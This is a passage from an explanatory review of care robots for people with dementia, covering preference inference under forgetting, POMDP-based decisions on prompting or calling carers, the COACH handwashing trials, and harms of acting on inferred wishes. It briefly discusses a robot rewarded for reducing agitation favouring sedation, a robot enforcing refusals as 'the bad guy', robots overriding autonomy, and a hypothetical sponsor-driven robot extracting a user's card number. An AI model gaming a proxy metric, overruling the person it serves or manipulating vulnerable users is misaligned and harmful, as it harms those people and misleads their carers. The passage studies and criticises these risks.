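Evans and colleagues built software that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In their setup, a simulated person looks for food on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. The software uses her route to estimate what she likes, which shops she thinks are open, how random her choices are, and how easily temptation sways her. To model temptation, they divided the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how impatient the person is. Someone who discounts rewards this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

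In one episode, Alice heads for the café by the shortest path but turns into a donut shop on the way. A simple noisy-rationality model can only explain this as a mistake. The fuller model can infer that she prefers the café, but not by enough to resist donuts when they are nearby. In another episode, Beth takes a longer route to the café. She may be avoiding the donuts, or she may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

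When people wrote their own explanations of these two episodes, the three most common kinds were also the three that the model rated highest. Evans and colleagues then showed 50 people an example in which Alice chose donuts twice and the café once. Of these people, 54% inferred that she preferred the café. The model gave this a probability of 0.59, while a model that left out temptation rated a preference for donuts as more likely. The 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The comparison also shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those of onlookers, not that they are correct, since nobody could ask Alice which she preferred.

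These simulated people could start with a false belief, but they never forgot what they learned. Someone with dementia may find the noodle shop closed on Monday, forget, and walk there again on Tuesday, so a model of her would need to let her return to an earlier belief.

### The same walks from different wishes

The kitchen example depended on a forgetting probability of 0.6, which the robot can't learn by counting trips. With the numbers above, the woman goes to the kitchen on 53% of occasions. A woman who never forgets her meals but is hungry 61% of the time would go just as often. Counting more trips would give the robot no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

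Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which covers everything that turns wishes into behaviour, including habits and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The woman may like being in the kitchen and act accordingly. She may dislike it and always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing and walk there anyway. All three accounts can fit a complete record of her movements perfectly.

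Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest account doesn't help identify the true one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each account. The absurd accounts are among the shortest, and reversing both the wishes and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. A believable account of what she wants, what she forgets and when would need a far longer program, though they argue for this claim without proving it. The whole result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

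People nevertheless interpret one another's behaviour all the time, and often agree on what it means. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. A care worker who sees a man trying the front door at dusk may decide that he wants to go home to his parents. She is relying on assumptions about what people want and how dementia misleads them, and a robot would need to acquire them too.

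### Wrong models and useful biases

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong it can be before it leads to wrong conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that software assuming people always choose the best action can go wrong if they depart from that at all. Software that assumes noisy rationality instead still identifies the best course of action as long as the person's best action in each situation is also the one she takes most often.

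Forgetting can break this condition. Suppose the robot has seen the woman eat lunch and must infer whether she would rather spend the next hour in the kitchen or in her armchair. She prefers the armchair. If she forgets that she has eaten 60% of the time, she still stays put 54% of the time, and the software infers her preference correctly. If she forgets more than two-thirds of the time, she gets up more often than she stays, and the software concludes that she prefers the kitchen. As her dementia progressed, the robot would mistake her memory loss for a change in preference.

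Other errors can do damage even when they are tiny. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small mistake about how fast future rewards lose value for a person, or about what her actions lead to, can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. A robot would make this sort of mistake with a woman who finds her way by the layout of a flat she left ten years ago, because it would assume she knew where the doors led. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that behaviour generally can't identify the best course of action for people who discount the future as Alice does. The results about small errors concern the worst case among all possible reward functions, so a robot choosing among five ordinary reasons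 for going to the kitchen may do considerably better.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ran simulations in which software inferred the preferences of people with various biases. When the software had the right model of the bias, it often learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In one test, drivers with four different sets of preferences had to merge into traffic. Those who planned far ahead all merged in much the same way, so the software learned nothing about their preferences. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared enough about speed behaved differently from the rest, which gave the software about as much information as cutting the four possibilities to two.

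When the software wrongly assumed noisy rationality, however, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In the kitchen example, the probability that the woman is hungry once she has gone there is 0.30. The prior of 0.2 is much closer to this than the 0.67 given by the model without forgetting. Chan and colleagues also found that getting the type of bias right was often enough, even with the wrong strength. If the robot set forgetting anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, its answer would lie between 0.42 and 0.24, still much closer to 0.30 than 0.67 is.

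Forgetting was not among the simulated biases, but it could plausibly help in a similar way. A woman who forgets that she has just heard her favourite record will choose afresh each time. Ten such choices may reveal more about her taste than one choice followed by nine made for variety.

### What breaks the tie

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for assumptions that would let software learn a person's biases from data. They assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that she is fairly good at getting what she wants or that the software already knows her aims in some of the tasks. A neural network trained on simulated people benefited from learning their biases, but its inaccurate planning outweighed that benefit. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what researchers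 already know about human biases.

For someone with dementia, known aims look like the most useful of these. She may plan differently in the evening than in the morning, and it is unclear how well she gets what she wants. But a carer can note the days on which she sees the woman finish a full lunch. Hunger is unlikely on those afternoons, so they show how often the woman goes to the kitchen when she isn't hungry, which is 46% of the time in the example. The robot doesn't need to separate forgetting from habit to use this figure. After 25 such lunches, the 46% could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction, which would put the probability of hunger between 0.23 and 0.43. The estimate may not hold later in the day, when she is both hungrier and more likely to have forgotten.

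Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that an observer can identify rewards exactly from behaviour if the observer knows one way of behaving whose average reward is zero in every situation. If the robot knew that sitting still was always worth nothing to the woman, it could measure the value of her other actions against that. In practice, the value of sitting may change during the day, since it may be restful at two o'clock and painful by five.

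Theoretical work has also begun to cover people whose skill changes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who acts badly at first and improves. They prove that some methods will recover that person's preferences, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. In progressive dementia, skill declines instead, so a robot that arrives early could learn the most from its first months with someone, provided it allows for later changes in what they want.

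A robot can also learn from how a person responds to its actions. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, argues that robots should learn from what people do during a task, because answers about imagined situations are a burden to collect and may not match what people want in the moment. In one of his examples, the robot puts something on the wrong shelf, the person moves it, and the robot infers that she likes blue objects on the bottom shelf. This correction is better evidence than a walk to the kitchen, because she has rejected one option for another. If she leaves the object where it is, she may be content or may have forgotten where it belongs, so the robot should treat this as weaker evidence than a correction.

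Even a short remark can narrow down what a person is trying to do. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that combines what people say with what they do. When someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water, the robot judges pasta more likely than rice, and the person's next action helps to confirm it. Someone with aphasia may manage only "hot" or "the red one", but that could still rule out most of the possible goals.

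### Language models as observers

Older systems needed a programmer to describe the home and the possible aims in detail. Some allowed for imperfect planning, as in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), where simulated people planned only part of the way and replanned as they went. Newer systems use language models for some of this work. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates how likely a person with a given aim and belief is to take each action. This saves writing a planner for every chore, but the estimates presumably reflect the people in the model's training text, most of whom can remember what they did recently.

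In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer a household member's aims without giving them the correct answers. The model takes in a person's actions and outputs several possible aims, each with a probability. Training rewards aims that are plausible in themselves and would make the observed actions likely, with a bonus for keeping several possibilities open. The researchers found that language models alone did not infer aims well enough, while methods that ran the full inverse-planning calculation were more accurate but slow. MindZero was faster and more accurate than those methods, and it helped people effectively in real time.

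Training without correct answers is attractive when the person can't supply them. But the system is rewarded for explaining the person's actions, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, a false explanation can fit those actions perfectly. In one illustration, a person laying the table picks up a second plate, and the model gives more weight to the possibility that the table needs more than one. Someone who has forgotten the first plate would also pick up a second. The system also treats some aims as implausible from the start, such as laying a table with wildly mismatched numbers of plates and cutlery. That is sensible for most households, but a confused person might lay the table that way.

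*UserHarness* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. It tracks what a person believes as she searches the home. If she looks in a container and moves on, the software can conclude that she no longer thinks the object is there. If a woman looking for her glasses opens the same drawer for the fourth time, the software would therefore treat the glasses as an unlikely aim and may infer that she wants something else. A relative would recognise that she had forgotten her earlier searches and help her look.

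*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes software closer to what she could use. It monitors a person at home, estimates what she believes about the objects around her, and chooses which ones to tell her about. With a simulated person, it chose far better than chance. For someone with dementia, the software would also have to lower its estimate of what she remembers as time passes. If she saw her glasses on the hall table at ten, the robot shouldn't assume at noon that she still knows where they are. Developers could tell a language model that the person forgets, but they would have to check whether the mistakes it predicted matched those of real people.

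### A test with impaired shoppers

One of these recent studies, *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026), did fit the usual formula to people with cognitive impairment. It used a spoken shopping task with 400 older adults, whose cognition ranged from normal to a major disorder. Participants told an assessor how to move a figure through a supermarket to collect ingredients for a dish, fetch something from the bakery and pay. A language model turned their words into steps on a map. The software then estimated how strongly each person favoured the better actions (α in the formula above), along with four measures of effort, such as pauses and length of speech.

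One participant with mild impairment doubled back and left without paying. A participant with a major disorder walked past the meat without buying any. The estimate of α alone distinguished impaired from unimpaired people with an area under the curve of only 0.68. A robot therefore shouldn't assume the same α for everyone, but α is too weakly linked to impairment for the robot to set it from a diagnosis.

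Kang and colleagues also used the model to find where people went wrong. They took the tenth of each person's actions that the model rated least likely. In 96% of these, the person was moving away from a shelf where she still had something to buy, compared with 28% of actions overall. Much of this difference arises because the model is designed to rate such moves as poor. Still, a robot that knew a woman was making tea could use the same method to notice the step at which she lost track of what she was doing.

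The software in this study was given the aim from the start, so the results don't show whether it could have worked out what an impaired shopper wanted. The formula also treats walking past the meat as noise and has no term for forgetting that it was on the list. A direct test would give people with dementia a chore, withhold its purpose from the software, and compare how well models that account for forgetting and models that don't can infer it. The researchers would also need to check along the way what each person was trying to do. Someone who sets out to make tea may have forgotten the tea by the time she reaches the kettle, so the instruction she received at the start would no longer be the correct answer.

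## Deciding whether to act, ask, wait or call a carer

To choose well, a robot needs to know how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely each possibility is. In the kitchen example, there was a 30% chance that the woman was hungry and a 64% chance that she had forgotten her lunch. On those odds, the robot could reasonably offer her a biscuit, since little happens if it is wrong, but offering a second dose of heart medicine would be reckless.

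### The pill question with costs

Suppose that, before asking the man who says yes too readily about his pill, the robot estimates a 70% chance that he has taken it. A missed dose has a penalty of 20, a double dose 40 and a call to a carer 2. These penalties are invented, and only their ratios matter. Suppose also that he takes the pill whenever the robot suggests it, and that a carer, when called, finds out what happened and puts it right.

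The expected loss is then 0.30 × 20 = 6 for leaving him alone and 0.70 × 40 = 28 for suggesting the pill. The table shows the same calculation after he answers, and after the reliable man in the earlier example answers.

| What the robot has heard | Chance he has taken it | Cost of leaving him alone | Cost of suggesting the pill | Cost of calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 6.0 | 28.0 | 2 |
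| Unreliable "yes" | 0.75 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 2 |
| Unreliable "no" | 0.44 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 2 |
| Reliable "yes" | 0.98 | 0.4 | 39.1 | 2 |
| Reliable "no" | 0.11 | 17.8 | 4.4 | 2 |

Calling a carer has the lowest expected loss before the robot asks the man, and it still does after either of his unreliable answers. The *value of information* is the expected loss of the best choice without the information minus the expected loss with it. His answer reduces the robot's uncertainty a little, but its value here is zero because the robot would call whatever he said.

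If no carer can be reached, the robot should suggest the pill only if the chance that the man has taken it is below one in three. The unreliable man's "no" lowers that chance only to 0.44, so the robot leaves him alone after either answer, and the expected loss stays at 6. With the reliable man, the robot leaves him alone after a "yes" and suggests the pill after a "no", which cuts the expected loss from 6 to 1.7. If a carer can be reached, the reliable man's answer helps less, because calling the carer already limits the expected loss to 2. His answer cuts it to 0.9, so the robot should ask him first as long as asking adds less than 1.1 to the loss.

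This arithmetic doesn't include whether the person is consulted, which many people would care about. A robot that rings a man's daughter about his pills without speaking to him is treating him as a patient to be managed, and he may mind that even if his answer would have changed nothing. One of the practitioners Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed said the robot should know whether a person "likes being told or asked". A designer could count being asked as a benefit in its own right. But asking a question and then ignoring the answer is hardly respectful either, so it would be better to ask about something he can still decide, such as whether to ring Anna or his neighbour.

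### Planning several steps ahead

A robot usually makes a series of choices, such as asking, waiting, looking in the pillbox and then calling a carer, and each step affects the information it has for the next. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a model for planning such sequences when the true situation is uncertain. Its designer lists the possible situations, the robot's actions and the observations it can make. The designer also has to supply the probability that each action changes one situation into another, the probability of each observation in each situation, and the penalty for each action in each situation.

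The robot holds a probability for every situation, and the full set of probabilities is its *belief state*. After taking action *a* and making observation *o*, it updates the probability of each situation *s′*:

new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum runs over every situation *s* that might have held before and works out what the action probably led to. The first factor then applies Bayes' rule to the observation, and the sign ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To choose an action, the robot looks for the lowest total of immediate and later costs:

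V(b) = min over a of [expected cost of a now + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b after a and o)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. A question is an action that has a small cost and usually changes only the belief state. Under the formula, the robot asks only when the better decisions that could follow are worth more than that cost. Waiting or moving can be worthwhile for the same reason. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) applies such planning to a robot that has to find a patient in a building before it can deliver a message. Driving to another room takes time but reveals whether the patient is there.

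### COACH, the handwashing assistant

*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes COACH, a system that uses a POMDP and worked with people with dementia. COACH has a camera above a sink, a screen and speakers. It isn't a robot, but it must also choose between acting, waiting and calling someone.

COACH follows the person's hands and the towel on video and estimates how likely each of 207,360 possible situations is. Each situation combines the stage of the task (whether the hands are dirty, soapy or clean, whether they are wet, and whether the water is running) and what the person is doing with guesses about how severe her dementia is, whether she is aware of what she is doing, and what kind of prompt she responds to. If she doesn't move for a long time, COACH lowers the probability that she is aware.

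At each step COACH can do nothing, play a prompt or call a carer. The shortest prompts give a basic instruction, longer ones add detail, and the most specific come with a video demonstration. COACH receives a large reward when the task is finished. Each prompt carries a penalty because prompts can make people feel less independent. The penalty is larger for specific prompts than for short ones, and larger for all prompts if the person is aware. A second prompt straight after the first adds a further penalty. Calling a carer carries a large penalty if the person is aware or responsive.

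The model also accounts for how COACH's prompts affect the behaviour it observes. If a woman's hands leave the tap without a prompt, she has probably turned the water on. If they leave just after a prompt to use the soap, she may have abandoned the tap to follow it.

In one session, a woman with moderate dementia rinsed her hands and began to dry them without having used soap. COACH gave a short prompt after 31 seconds, played a video after 49 and called the carer after about 70. The carer pointed to the soap, and the woman used it. According to the clinical report on the trial, she often answered soap prompts with "No thank you, I don't want to", but COACH had no speech recognition and could not tell a refusal from a failure to respond.

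Hoey and colleagues compared the POMDP with two simpler rules on simulated people. The POMDP scored 4.8, a set of hand-written thresholds on the same probabilities scored 4.6, and a rule that treated the most likely situation as certain scored 2.9. Perfect knowledge of the situation would have given a score of 7.9. The POMDP's lead was not statistically significant over either rule, so a designer could reasonably start with the thresholds, which are far easier to explain to a family. The rule that treated the most likely situation as certain tended to prompt too soon, because it picked one situation and spoke even when several were about equally likely, while the POMDP could wait for the person's next movement.

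### Six people at the sink

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports an eight-week test of COACH with six residents of a care facility in Toronto. The residents alternated between two weeks with a carer's help and two weeks with COACH. With COACH, the five residents with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without the carer's help, up from 4.4. The carer had to step in about 0.65 times per session instead of 1.7, a drop of roughly 60%. Two of the five residents account for more than 90% of that drop, and two others had needed almost no help to begin with. The sixth resident, who had severe dementia, completed more steps alone with COACH, but the carer still had to step in more than 15 times per session.

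It isn't clear that the prompts produced the improvement. COACH gave 147 correct prompts and 152 wrong ones, and people completed a step in response to only 30 of the correct ones. The carer's role also differed. In the weeks without COACH, she stood by and prompted whenever she thought it necessary, but in the COACH weeks she waited outside unless the system called her or she was worried. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH's longer waits may have helped, because people sometimes carried on correctly after a pause longer than most carers would allow. If so, some of the benefit came from waiting, and a carer who held back might have achieved it without any software, but the trial didn't test this.

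Of the 152 false alarms, 107 were prompts to use the soap, and 59 of these came after the person had finished washing. The designers had made the probabilities drift slowly from "finished" back to "not washed" so that COACH could recover if it had wrongly classed the task as finished. When someone dried their hands slowly, the probabilities drifted far enough to trigger a prompt. The designers planned to stop the guidance once the probability that the hands were clean and dry passed a threshold.

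When COACH gave wrong prompts, one resident asked what she had done, then told it to shut up. The man who followed prompts most often was probably the worst affected, because a wrong one could send him back to an earlier step and confuse him so much that the carer had to help. COACH's designers gave prompts a penalty to represent lost independence, but it did not account for this confusion. The penalty for a wrong prompt should arguably be larger when the person usually complies.

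### Starting with the least help

COACH gives *graded help*, starting with a short prompt, then showing a video, then calling a carer. Occupational therapists recommend giving people only as much help as they need, so that they keep doing what they can. Starting with the least help also lets the robot learn how much a person needs, since someone who acts on a brief reminder has shown that she needs nothing more.

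*Assist-As-Needed* applies the idea to medication, using the humanoid robot Pepper. Someone who has merely forgotten gets a spoken reminder. If that isn't enough, the robot adds gestures. For someone who needs full guidance, it leads the way to the medicine, points to the bottle and gives step-by-step instructions. The researchers tested it with 12 healthy adults, half of whom were familiar with dementia care. Participants took an average of 29.7 seconds to find a pill bottle when the robot guided them and 91.8 seconds when it only gave spoken help on request.

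They always searched with spoken help first, though, so practice may account for part of the difference. The robot's route also led to a place where the researchers had told it the bottle might be. The experiment compared two fixed amounts of help and did not test whether the robot could tell when to switch between them, which is the hard part with someone whose abilities vary from day to day. The routine ends when the user confirms having taken the medicine, so it would often end too early with the man who says yes too readily.

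Some developers let software learn when to give more help. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* describes a program that chooses between no assistance, encouragement, a hint phrased as a question ("Is there anything missing?") and a direct instruction. The program learned from a simulated patient, so the quality of its choices depends on how closely the simulation matches real patients.

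A fixed sequence can be too slow in an emergency. If a man with a healing hip fracture is getting out of bed at night, the robot should call someone at once and talk to him until help arrives. A POMDP with a large penalty for falls would skip the lower levels without needing a special rule. UNH planned for its robot to give a few reminders and then alert a carer, which would need a separate exception for emergencies.

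### When a failing robot should ask

Robots also have to decide whether to ask for help with their own mistakes. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, studied a simulated robot arm that had failed to find, grasp or place an object. They caused the failures, so they knew the right diagnosis. The robot could act on its own diagnosis, consult another sensor or ask a simulated human, who answered correctly 80% of the time, vaguely 15% and wrongly 5%.

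A correct repair cost 1, a wrong one 11 in total, and a question 3. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are

act: 11 − 10p

ask: 6 − 1.5p

and asking is cheaper when *p* is below about 0.59. If a question costs only 1, the robot should ask whenever *p* is below 0.82, and if it costs 10 it should never ask.

The threshold depends just as much on how reliable the person's answers are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she is right 40% of the time, vague 40% and wrong 20%. The expected loss from asking is then 10 − 4p, and asking is worthwhile only if the robot's own diagnosis is right less than 17% of the time. The formula also assumes that the robot follows any definite answer, but when her answers are unreliable, the robot would do better to combine them with its own evidence, as in the pill example.

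Pathak and Krishna tested six small, open AI models that process images and text, and none adjusted how often it asked according to the cost of asking. When the cost was stated, three asked every time, however high it was. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Asking raised accuracy to between 70% and 81%, close to the human's own reliability. But when the human replied in everyday words instead of naming one of the listed causes, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. Larger models may well cope better, but someone with aphasia is even less likely to answer in the robot's vocabulary. Developers should therefore measure the value of a question using the kind of replies their users give.

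Reading the robot's sensors was sometimes a better way to find out what had gone wrong than asking a person. The force sensors revealed the cause of a failed grasp almost fully, while the camera mostly missed it. Once asking a question carried a high enough penalty, reading the force sensors was the best choice for four of the six models. The equivalent in a home is checking the pillbox before disturbing anyone.

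### Carers who rely on the robot's log

The pill calculation assumed that a carer who gets a call can find out what happened. A neighbour can come round and count the tablets, but a daughter in another town may only have an app that shows the robot's own log.

Suppose the sensor has detected no movement of the pill bottle. With the error rates used earlier (5% when he takes the pill, against 90% when he doesn't), the chance that he has taken it falls from 70% to 11%. Calling still has a cost of 2, while suggesting the pill has an expected cost of 4.6, so the robot calls. The daughter checks the app and replies that he hasn't had it. If the software treats her as an independent witness who is right 80% of the time, the probability drops to 3% and the expected cost of suggesting the pill appears to be only 1.3, so the robot suggests it. But her reply added nothing to the sensor's evidence,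 so the real chance of a double dose is still 11%.

The robot can reduce this risk by asking her how she knows and by questioning her before it shows her the log, as with the man himself. If she has spoken to her father, her answer adds some new information, but little if he says yes to everything. If she has only read the log, the robot should leave the probability unchanged and look for someone who can check the pillbox.

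A robot's own prompts can mislead it in a similar way. Twice in one COACH session, a prompt began just as the woman started the action it described. COACH counted these actions as responses to its prompts, but Hoey and colleagues remark that it may have overestimated the prompts' effect.

### Too many calls

If a call carries a penalty of 2 and a missed dose a penalty of 20, calling is better than leaving the man in the example alone whenever the chance of a missed dose is above 10%. A robot that followed this rule exactly could make nine needless calls for every useful one. In his case it would call every day, and on seven days out of ten the carer would find that he had taken his pill.

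Few carers would tolerate that for long. In the study by Akinrintoyo and Salomons, ten of the 14 carers and practitioners wanted the robot to involve a carer in some cases, but seven said a carer's tolerance strongly affects whether a household keeps using a system. People who get too many false alarms begin to ignore alerts (alert fatigue), which changes the expected cost of calling. If the daughter responds to only half the calls and the robot otherwise leaves her father alone, that cost rises from 2 to 5. If she responds to fewer than a third, calling is worse than doing nothing.

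The fifth call to a carer in a week does more harm than the first, which a fixed penalty per call can't represent. The robot could raise the penalty with each recent call, much as COACH penalises repeated prompts more heavily, and save anything that isn't urgent for one evening message. Prompts to the person can also become unwelcome over time, like the New Hampshire shoe reminder that Sanborn describes.

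### Who sets the costs

Hoey and colleagues set COACH's penalties by hand and acknowledge that designers should obtain them carefully from carers and users. In the trial, COACH earned nearly 80% of the score it had reached in simulation. That suggests the model described handwashing fairly well, but the score depended on the designers' own penalties, so it can't show whether the residents would have agreed with them.

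Carers and the people they look after may well disagree about when a robot should act without being asked. *Designing Socially Assistive Robots for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementia Patients* (Koutentakis, Pilozzi and Huang, 2020) describes a survey in which potential users wanted to start mental exercises themselves, while carers and medical staff thought the robot should start them. All three groups agreed that the robot should act by itself on matters of safety.

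Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, explored such differences with illustrated stories about an AI agent in the home. In one, the agent locks the front door when a man with memory problems tries to leave, then messages his wife. The researchers showed the stories to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and to nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and a family carer. The healthy participants mostly wanted an agent that stayed in the background and did what they told it. Those with memory problems wanted it to be more active and to speak up for them when they no longer could, and one suggested naming it in her legal papers. Carers generally wanted the final say because they felt responsible. They feared both missing something important and getting a constant stream of alerts.

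This was a small study of reactions to imagined situations, and everyone in it was well enough to consent. But it gives a reason to agree on the drawbacks of each option early, while the person can still take part, and to revisit them as her condition changes. It also shows that a call can harm the person as well as burden the carer. One woman with memory problems worried that an agent would "rat you out" to her children about her driving. If the robot counts only the carer's time, it will treat telling her children as having almost no drawback.

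People can't easily rate the harm of a missed dose as 20, but they can answer questions about trade-offs. A carer who would accept up to nine needless calls to catch one missed dose is treating the missed dose as ten times as bad as a call, as in the example. A pharmacist can advise on how harmful a missed or double dose of a particular drug would be.

The family also needs to see what a change of setting does. Suppose the daughter finds the daily calls too much and raises the penalty for a call from 2 to 6. The robot now acts on her father's unreliable answer, leaving him alone when he says yes and calling her only when he says no. She gets a call about once every six days instead of every day. But on 21% of days he will miss his pill but say yes, and nobody will know. She should see that figure before she confirms the change.

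## Harms of acting on inferred preferences, and safeguards

The father in the last example will never complain about the pills he misses, because he believes he has taken them. When a robot guesses wrong about someone like him, the mistake can go on for months.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, describe a nurse on a dementia ward in the north-east of England who brought a woman painkillers for her knee. The woman made clear that she didn't want them. When the nurse insisted, the woman let the nurse put the tablets in her mouth, but later spat them out. Within minutes of spitting them out, she had forgotten the whole exchange. A robot that logged only whether the tablets went into her mouth would have recorded a success, and the woman could not have corrected it the next day.

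A correction rule that suits most people can fail badly for those who cannot remember or report their needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot turns on the radio at breakfast for a woman who dislikes it, and that it drops any routine after three objections in a week. If she objects on 80% of mornings, there is a 0.5% chance that the routine will continue after the first week. If she objects on only 20%, perhaps because she doesn't connect the noise with the robot, the chance is 85%. A threshold of one objection would protect her better, but the robot would then also drop routines she likes if she objected once after a bad night.

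A robot's guess about what a person wants can be right at first and wrong later. Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Somebody That I Used to Know* that most methods for learning preferences assume that preferences and abilities stay constant. In people with dementia, both change over the years and within a day. A woman who liked company after supper in March may find it too much in October, when she may also be less able to say so. Kubota and colleagues argue from cases and earlier research and don't measure how often such errors happen.

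### How a guess becomes a routine

A robot also influences the behaviour it learns from. Suppose it infers that a woman likes tea, so over 50 afternoons it offers her tea 40 times and juice 10 times. She is polite and accepts nine offers in ten, whatever the drink. The log shows 36 teas and 9 juices, and software that only counts drinks will infer a four-to-one preference for tea. But she accepted both drinks at the same rate, so the log contains no evidence that she prefers either.

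Dividing acceptances by offers solves this only while the robot keeps offering juice. If it stops, it will never find out that it was wrong. But learning by trying things out can upset people. Kubota and colleagues warn that a robot that doesn't yet know how much noise and activity a person can tolerate may distress her while it finds out.

A robot that acts on a guess about what a person wants can make the guess come true. If it offers tea at four o'clock for some months, the person may come to expect and want it. This matters little with tea, but it matters more if the robot suggests television whenever they get up. They walk less, their legs weaken, and eventually they prefer to stay seated.

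Someone could also deliberately use a robot to influence a person with dementia. Kubota and colleagues imagine a friendly robot that asks its user to buy a meal kit from a sponsor and read out her credit card number. They give no example of a care robot doing this, but social media companies already use what they know about people to sell them things. A person with dementia is less able to notice or report being influenced in this way.

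### Calm, convenience and the yoghurt

Nobody can measure contentment directly, so a developer may measure something easier, such as how often a person shouts or paces. Cooney, Pashami and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Improper Treatment of Persons with Dementia by Care Robots*, give the example of an agitated person who receives medicine for anxiety when the real problem is arthritic pain. The medicine may calm her for a while, but the pain continues. The example is hypothetical, but it shows the risk of rewarding a robot for reducing agitation, since sedation and exhaustion would both look like good care. A second measure that calm alone wouldn't improve, such as whether she winces on standing or still joins in at lunch, would catch some of these cases.

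Finished tasks can also be a misleading measure of what a person wants. *Care That Matters* describes a nursing-home resident who asked for a sandwich but got yoghurt because an assistant nurse wanted to be sure the resident swallowed some medication. A robot that learned the resident's tastes from what they ate would have recorded a liking for yoghurt, and the next member of staff to read the entry would have mistaken the nurse's shortcut for the resident's preference.

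Carers may also want the robot to enforce unpleasant decisions for them. One carer told Kubota's team about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who felt ill and wanted to eat only ice lollies, more than ten a day. They made her happy, but they upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar. Carers in the study suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her. This would spare an exhausted carer many arguments, but it would leave the woman with nobody to argue with and make a human decision look like a fixed feature of the machine. A doctor might well think that someone with cancer and no appetite should have her lollies, but a robot set to enforce a diabetic diet would refuse them without prompting anyone to consider this.

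Kubota and colleagues consider gentler alternatives to a flat refusal, such as explaining the reason or changing the subject. They acknowledge that these protect the person's health by restricting their autonomy. A robot that has learned what else the person enjoys would be especially good at changing the subject, so learning a person's preferences also makes it easier to steer them away from what they asked for.

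### Being watched and being over-helped

A robot that infers needs has to collect a lot of private information, including when a resident sleeps and how often she goes to the bathroom. In *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, Kropf (2025) argues that critics exaggerate this problem. He says that a nurse who walks down the corridor with a resident is watching her too, that most people would find some monitoring reasonable, and that a machine programmed to protect privacy is less likely than a person to give secrets away. But a robot can store what it records for relatives to search years later, while a nurse forgets most of what she sees. Privacy settings also don't protect a resident from people who can change them, which usually includes her family.

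Some families in the New Hampshire project were uncomfortable with cameras, and Sanborn reports that the researchers were looking at alternatives such as wearable devices. A wristband doesn't film visitors, but it can monitor the person even in the bathroom, and it works only while the person wears it.

The best field evidence on unneeded help comes from the same project. One man was interested at first in a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it too intrusive. Jing Wang, the nursing researcher on the team, told Sanborn that it "was starting to affect his sense of independence", because he felt he already knew how to do this. The harm came from repeating a reminder he had agreed to, not from anything the robot had inferred. If he would have picked the right shoes on 19 days out of 20, then 19 of every 20 reminders were unnecessary, although the other one might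 have prevented a fall.

This is one man's experience, and Sanborn does not report measuring whether the reminders changed what the man could do for himself. He could also tell researchers what bothered him, and they listened. A man with more advanced dementia might just have stopped going for walks. If the robot spoke up only when he headed for the door in slippers, he would gain some independence but lose some privacy, because the robot would have to watch his feet.

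On Kropf's view of *relational autonomy*, people direct their lives with the help of those around them, and someone who knows a woman's values can help her live by them when she can no longer explain them. He thinks robots could help by finding out what she wants and helping her do it, though he limits the argument to early dementia. He accepts that a person who freely decides to stay in her chair is acting autonomously, but he also claims that a robot strengthens her autonomy when it stops her falling out of the chair. Preventing the fall may well be right, but if she was trying to get up, the robot has overruled her. Calling this autonomy hides the override, much as Donnelly feared that carers would present their own decisions as interpretations of someone's will.

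### Lies told to spare distress

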